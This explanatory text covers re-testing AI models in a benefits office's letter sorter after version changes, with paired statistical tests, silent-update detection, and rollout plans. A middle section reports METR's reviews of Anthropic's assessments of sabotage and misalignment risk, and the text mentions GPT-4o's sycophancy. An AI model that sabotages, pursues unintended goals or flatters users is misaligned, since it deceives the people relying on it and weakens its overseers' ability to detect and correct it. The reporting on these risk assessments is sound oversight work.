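In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. The share of programming answers that ran without edits fell from 52% to 10%, and many people concluded that GPT-4 was getting worse.

*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* disputed this. The newer version had started to add text around its code. The original study counted these answers as failures because they would not run as written, but it never checked whether the code itself was correct.

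The mathematics test had a different flaw. It asked whether each of 500 numbers was prime, and all 500 were. When the critics tried 500 numbers that were not prime, the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "not prime", and neither was doing the division. A model that always answers "prime" scores 100% on a test made only of primes, and one that always answers "not prime" scores zero, but both would score 50% on a test with equal numbers of primes and non-primes. Zou himself said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very hard to say in general whether the models were getting better or worse.

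The critics accepted that a change in behaviour can break a product even if the model is as capable as before. If a new version of the letter sorter writes "Queue: Appeals" instead of "Appeals", the fixed rule will reject every answer and clerks will have to sort all the post. The model's judgement may be just as good, and a small change to the instructions or the rule would fix the problem. The office should score format and judgement separately so that it can tell which has changed.

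### Testing a new version

A re-test can reuse the letters and answer key that the office already has:

1. Pin the version. The software should request one exact version of the model, so that the sorter never moves to another without a decision. The instructions and settings should stay fixed too.
2. Run the old and new versions on the same letters, several times each. Stored results for the old version aren't enough, because its servers may have changed since.
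3. Compare the results letter by letter.
4. Apply the acceptance thresholds to each kind of error separately.
5. Keep a fallback until the new version has proved itself in live use.

Suppose the office runs both versions on 500 random letters and counts a letter as correct only if both the queue and the urgent flag are correct.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 463 | 12 |
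| Old version wrong | 20 | 5 |

Accuracy rises by 1.6 percentage points, from 95.0% to 96.6%. To see whether this could be luck, the office can use *McNemar's test*, which looks only at the 32 letters that one version got right and the other got wrong. If the versions were equally good, each of these letters would be as likely to be a fix as a break, like the toss of a coin. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 20 to 12, in either direction, is

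*p* = 2 × [C(32, 0) + C(32, 1) + … + C(32, 12)] / 2³² ≈ 0.22

where C(32, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* letters from 32. Two equally good versions would produce such a split about one time in five, so the test doesn't show that the new version is better. With 32 changed letters, it would take 23 fixes and 9 breaks to get *p* below the usual 0.05.

The office may only need to know that the new version isn't much worse, though, particularly if the old one is about to be retired. The 95% interval for the change in accuracy runs from a loss of about 0.6 points to a gain of about 3.8, which is fairly reassuring about average accuracy.

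But 12 letters that the office used to handle correctly are now wrong, which is equivalent to 480 a month. Researchers call such cases *negative flips*. They can do more harm than the same number of old mistakes, because staff know where the old version goes wrong but not yet where to look for the new errors. Some of the 32 changes may also be ordinary variation between runs. If two runs of the old version differ on eight letters, several of the changes will probably disappear when the office repeats the comparison.

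The next step is to see which letters broke.

| Right answer | Letters | Fixed | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| New claims, evidence or general enquiries | 330 | 15 | 2 |
| Payments or changes of circumstances | 120 | 4 | 2 |
| Appeals | 50 | 1 | 8 |

Accuracy on appeals has fallen by 14 points, although overall accuracy has risen. McNemar's test on the nine appeals letters whose results changed gives *p* ≈ 0.04. The evidence is weaker than this value suggests, because the office examined three groups, which made a chance result more likely. But appeals have a legal deadline, so the office should not adopt the new version yet. Staff wrote the instructions by trial and error with the old version, and the new one may respond differently to a sentence about disputed decisions. Staff can rewrite that sentence and test it on fresh appeals letters.

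The 500 letters include only about ten urgent ones, so the office can learn almost nothing from them about missed emergencies. It also has to run the new version on its separate set of 299 urgent letters. If the new version misses one, it fails that test, no matter how many errors it fixes on payment letters.

An office can fall back on the old version only until that version is retired. If it switches a week before Opus 4.5 retires, it can go back for only a week. After that, it needs either clerks who can sort the post by hand or a second model it has already tested.

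### *Test Before You Deploy*

*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) turns a similar procedure into a general framework. A "production contract" defines what the model must do, with measurable limits. Separate tests cover each category of risk. If an update breaks a limit, a "compatibility gate" blocks it until someone has reviewed it. For a programming assistant, the gate might require that database code pass more than 95% of its tests, that structured data always be in the right format, and that there be no security violations.

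They tried it on seven Claude models, running each of 25 prompts by hand three to five times on Claude's website. Password and database functions stayed fairly stable from model to model, but tasks that required data in a strict format did not. Sonnet 4 wrote one program in JavaScript instead of Python, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in unrequested fields. An average score could have hidden these failures.

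The trial shows that the method can find regressions but is too small to show how often they occur or how many the method would miss. Chishti and colleagues report that a database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a security test the next, which they take as a sign of a silent infrastructure change. Ordinary variation between runs could explain that just as well. They acknowledge that they set their limits by intuition and that nobody knows how many repetitions are enough. They also cite the 2023 study of GPT-4 as an example of behaviour changing without a new version, but that study compared two dated versions that OpenAI offered separately.

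### Detecting a change nobody announced

The office knows to test again when it receives a retirement notice, but it gets no warning of a silent update. It could check for one by repeating the 500-letter test every day. Each run would cost about $3, at $3 per million input tokens and about 2,000 tokens for each letter with its instructions. Researchers have developed tests that cost far less and detect much smaller changes.

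The method in Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, uses a single letter, "x", as the prompt. It requests one token of output together with the logarithms of the probabilities of the leading candidates. These values vary slightly from request to request even if nothing has changed, so the method compares averages from two periods:

*S* = (1/*n*) Σ |*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ|

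Here *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the average log probabilities of token *i* in the two periods, and *n* is the number of tokens. To judge whether *S* is large, the software shuffles the requests between the periods many times and counts how often the shuffled data give a value at least as large as the original. In tests on small models, the method could detect a single step of extra training. Checking a model every hour for a year would cost about $0.14, compared with $146 and $332 for two older methods.

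The researchers checked 189 hosted models roughly every hour for over four months and found 37 suspected changes, none of them in OpenAI's 19 models. Thirty-four affected *open-weight* models, whose weights anyone can download, but most of the models they checked were open-weight. They asked four hosting companies about the earlier changes. Two did not reply, and two said they could not share details. Without confirmation, the researchers can't be sure that all 37 changes were real.

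Only 23% of the reachable hosted models on one large marketplace returned log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a second method that needs only the output tokens. It looks for prompts on which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely. At temperature zero, the model then gives one token on some runs and the other on the rest. Even a tiny change to the weights breaks the tie, and the model then gives the same token every time.

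Suppose the office finds five such prompts and runs each three times a day. If a prompt's two top tokens are equally likely, all three runs give the same token 25% of the time. All five prompts do so on the same day only about once in 1,000 days (0.25⁵), so a day on which none of them varies is good evidence of a change.

Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 inexpensive hosted models in this way for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. In one case, according to a public log, the hosting company Together AI had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model with twice as many weights. A customer who had pinned the old name would have received answers from the new model. But the method works best at a temperature close to zero, which the newest Claude models no longer allow.

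False alarms also build up when a model is tested every day. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) uses a statistic called an *e-value*, which works like the winnings of a bettor who starts with £1 and bets each day that the model has changed. If it hasn't, the bets are fair at best, so the chance of ever reaching £20 is at most 5%. The office can therefore look at the result every day and stop whenever it likes. Customers who rent an open-weight model can also compare it with their own copy, as in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025). Its test is designed to work even if the host substitutes a different model for only some of the requests.

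All these methods show that something has changed, but not whether the change matters to anyone's letters. An alarm should therefore trigger a run of the office's own test set. These methods can also miss a change that affects few requests. In early August 2025, a fault at Anthropic affected 0.8% of requests. At that rate, if 15 requests are sent in a day, there is an 89% chance that none of them reaches a faulty server.

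### Reviews and releases

Anthropic lists the earliest date it might retire each current model, apparently a year after the model's release. These dates imply that it released Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, 4.7 on 16 April, 4.8 on 28 May, 5 on 24 July and 5.5 on 22 September, or about one version every eight weeks. It gave 60 to 62 days' notice for every retirement it announced in 2026, compared with about six months for Opus 3.

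Outside reviews have had trouble keeping up with new model releases. The evaluation group METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage by Opus 4.6 and published the review on 12 March, 29 days after the date of the report. Its review of a second February report took longer. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* considered whether Opus 4.6 or a weaker model could cause a catastrophe by automating research, and found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR (2026) published this review on 8 May, three weeks after the release of Opus 4.7.

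In August, Anthropic reported that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (ones that pursue goals their developers did not intend) was low as of July. METR published its assessment on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

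Their agreement rested on the models' abilities, which new versions are meant to improve, so it stays useful only for a limited time. Between mid-July and 20 October, Anthropic released six more models, including Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. The verdict on the July models may well hold for these too, but the review doesn't establish that. The review was also fairly light. It was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto its publication, though it removed nothing.

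On 5 November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, and added that they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic's next two models appeared four days later.

A reviewer can work faster by checking less. METR (2026) published an evaluation of Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, apparently the model's release day, after running it on 38 difficult software tasks. The tasks were too few and too easy to establish an upper limit on what the model could do, so METR also relied on past trends and a little information from Anthropic.

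These reviews concern far greater dangers than misdirected post, but the office faces the same timing problem. It needed more than four months to collect enough urgent handwritten letters for its first test, over twice the 60 days' notice that Anthropic gives. It can reuse those letters to test the next model in an afternoon. Rewriting the instructions might take a week, a shadow run two weeks and a limited release four. This just fits into the 60 days if the office starts on the first day and nothing goes seriously wrong.

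Evidence about people takes longest to renew, because the office can't rerun its reviewers on stored data. If reviewers caught 70 of 100 planted errors from the old version, they might catch fewer from a new one whose mistakes are more plausible. Clinical research has the same difficulty. The three-month trial with physicians in Pakistan in 2025 measured their response to ChatGPT-4o, but the follow-up trial already used ChatGPT-5.1.

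One practitioner whose views Rao and colleagues collected for NIST mentioned the difficulty of "adapting to rapid releases from vendors" and of checking that new features comply with policy before staff use them. Participants also asked how to keep documentation up to date, and how people who label outputs by hand could work alongside model graders as systems grow. Another practitioner said that months can pass before an organisation approves a study, even one exempt from the rules on research with human subjects. These are individual opinions, but NIST's own timetable supports the point about delays, since it released the findings about ten months after the last workshop.

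The office doesn't have to switch models at every release. If it adopts a model soon after launch and keeps it until the provider retires it, it may need to switch only about once a year. The office misses some improvements this way, but it spends most of the year running a system it has tested.

### What each remedy gives up

**Automatic re-tests.** The office can rerun the test set automatically and have caseworkers read only the letters whose result changed. In the example, that means 32 letters and less than three hours' work, compared with about 42 hours for all 500. Caseworkers would miss the five letters that both versions got wrong, and any letter on which both versions match a mistake in the answer key. The method also saves little time on drafted replies, because a new version will word nearly all of them differently. A model grader can narrow down which replies to read, but the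 office has to measure the grader's error rates again for the new version. A fixed test also can't find a kind of fault that nobody has thought to test for, such as GPT-4o's sycophancy.

Supporting old versions for two years would halve the number of times customers are forced to change models. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* gives the cost and complexity of keeping old models available as the reason for retiring them, so customers would presumably have to pay for the extra time. They would also keep the old model's weaknesses, including any known tricks for manipulating it. Support also doesn't guarantee that a model's behaviour stays the same, since Anthropic's three faults all affected models it still supported.

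An office that runs an open-weight model on its own computers decides when the weights change, and no provider can retire its copy. It can also use the slower software that gives identical outputs on every run. But it has to buy or rent the hardware, hire people who can maintain it, and accept a model that may be less capable than the best hosted ones. It also has to keep re-testing, because its staff can introduce regressions when they update the software that runs the model. Renting an open-weight model from a hosting company doesn't give the office this control, as Together AI's redirection showed.

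**Change plans approved in advance.** The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets the maker of an AI medical device submit a *predetermined change control plan* with its application. The plan describes the expected changes, how the maker will develop and test each one, and their possible benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

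The benefits office could write a one-page version for the head of the service to sign. Staff could move the sorter to a newer version from the same provider without new approval if the newer version meets every limit in the specification, misses none of the 299 urgent letters, breaks no more than two letters in any group, and completes a two-week shadow run. Any other change, such as a different provider or permission to change records, would need her approval.

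Such a plan saves time because people argue about the limits before the model's retirement date puts them under pressure. But it covers only changes that somebody foresaw and that the office controls, so it doesn't cover unannounced updates. It also removes a chance for an outsider to notice something the limits don't measure.

Small losses can also add up. If each of five updates lowers accuracy by half a point, and the plan allows that much each time, the sorter ends up 2.5 points worse without any update breaking the rule. The office should therefore compare each new version's results with those of both the version it replaces and the version the head of the service first approved.
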